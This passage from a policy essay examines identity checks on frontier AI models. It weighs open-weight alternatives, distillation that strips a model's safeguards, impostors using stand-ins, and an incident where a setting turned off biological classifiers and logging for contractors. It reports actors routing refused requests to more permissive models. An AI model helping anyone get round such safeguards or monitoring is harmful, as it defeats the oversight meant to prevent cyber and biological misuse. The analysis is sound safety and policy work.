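Identity checks can't restrict access to a capability that people can download. Once someone is running an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer can't close an account, see a request or ask for a passport. A check on a similar commercial model therefore keeps out only people who lack the hardware or skill to run the open-weight one.

Some of the actors in Anthropic's report already had alternatives. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences also ran a model on an internal network. The virologists' platform began sending a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. A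 strict check at one company therefore achieves little if a rival offers the same capability without one.

A check can give defenders time. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability six to nine months after the best commercial ones, defenders with early access have that long to find and fix weaknesses. The lag is an estimate for Chinese models in general and could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology.

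Training other models on a frontier model's answers may shorten the time until attackers no longer need an account. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, used Claude's answers to train recent versions. Checks that slow bulk copying could therefore keep attackers dependent on accounts for longer, even though they do little against an attacker who wants an account now.

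### Wider access or false assurance

OpenAI justifies identity checks by arguing that refusing every request about hacking would leave defenders without help. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company's answer as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. In its plan for national cyber defence, OpenAI proposes access levels based on trust, need and how many other people the applicant's work protects.

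The benefits of wider access could be large. OpenAI says its security tool Codex Security had contributed to repairing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April 2026. Wider access can be worthwhile even if some impostors pass the checks. Suppose that 5,000 approved defenders each repair one serious flaw a year, while ten impostors each break into ten networks. Access does more good than harm if every 50 repairs prevent more than one equally serious break-in. The case for access is stronger if the impostors could have carried out some of the attacks with another model.

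Qian argues that the checks wrongly assume that the company can connect behaviour to an identifiable person and that suspending an account ends that person's access. Neither assumption holds when people use transfer stations, so a company that treats the checks as protection may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Qian also includes the harm to stand-ins, whose faces criminals can reuse to fake employment records or make deepfakes.

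OpenAI itself expects some misuse, so the dispute is mainly about how much harm impostors could do before somebody noticed, which depends on the subject. A company can usually restore its systems after a break-in, and defenders can repair the flaw for everyone. A released pathogen can't be recalled, and a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update. Ten impostors among 5,000 members might therefore be tolerable in a network security programme but not in a virology one.

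The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former American defence official responsible for biological threats, wants only trusted researchers to have AI tools with advanced biological abilities, and would deny them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. The prices of stand-ins suggest that a passport check could not enforce such a rule, so enforcement would have to rely on vetting institutions and monitoring how their staff use the model. Anthropic raised another problem in February, saying that restricting every use relevant to new biological weapons could hold back beneficial research, and that it didn't know whether the benefits of doing so would justify that loss.

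Anthropic's experience with its contractors supports Qian's warning about false assurance. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the biological classifiers for them also switched off the records that would have let staff notice misuse. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a Claude model search the affected conversations. Staff then read the most worrying ones, excluding deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But for eleven months Anthropic had relied on vendors to keep dangerous people out, without the records it needed to check whether they were doing so. A developer can give approved users fewer refusals and still log and review everything they ask.
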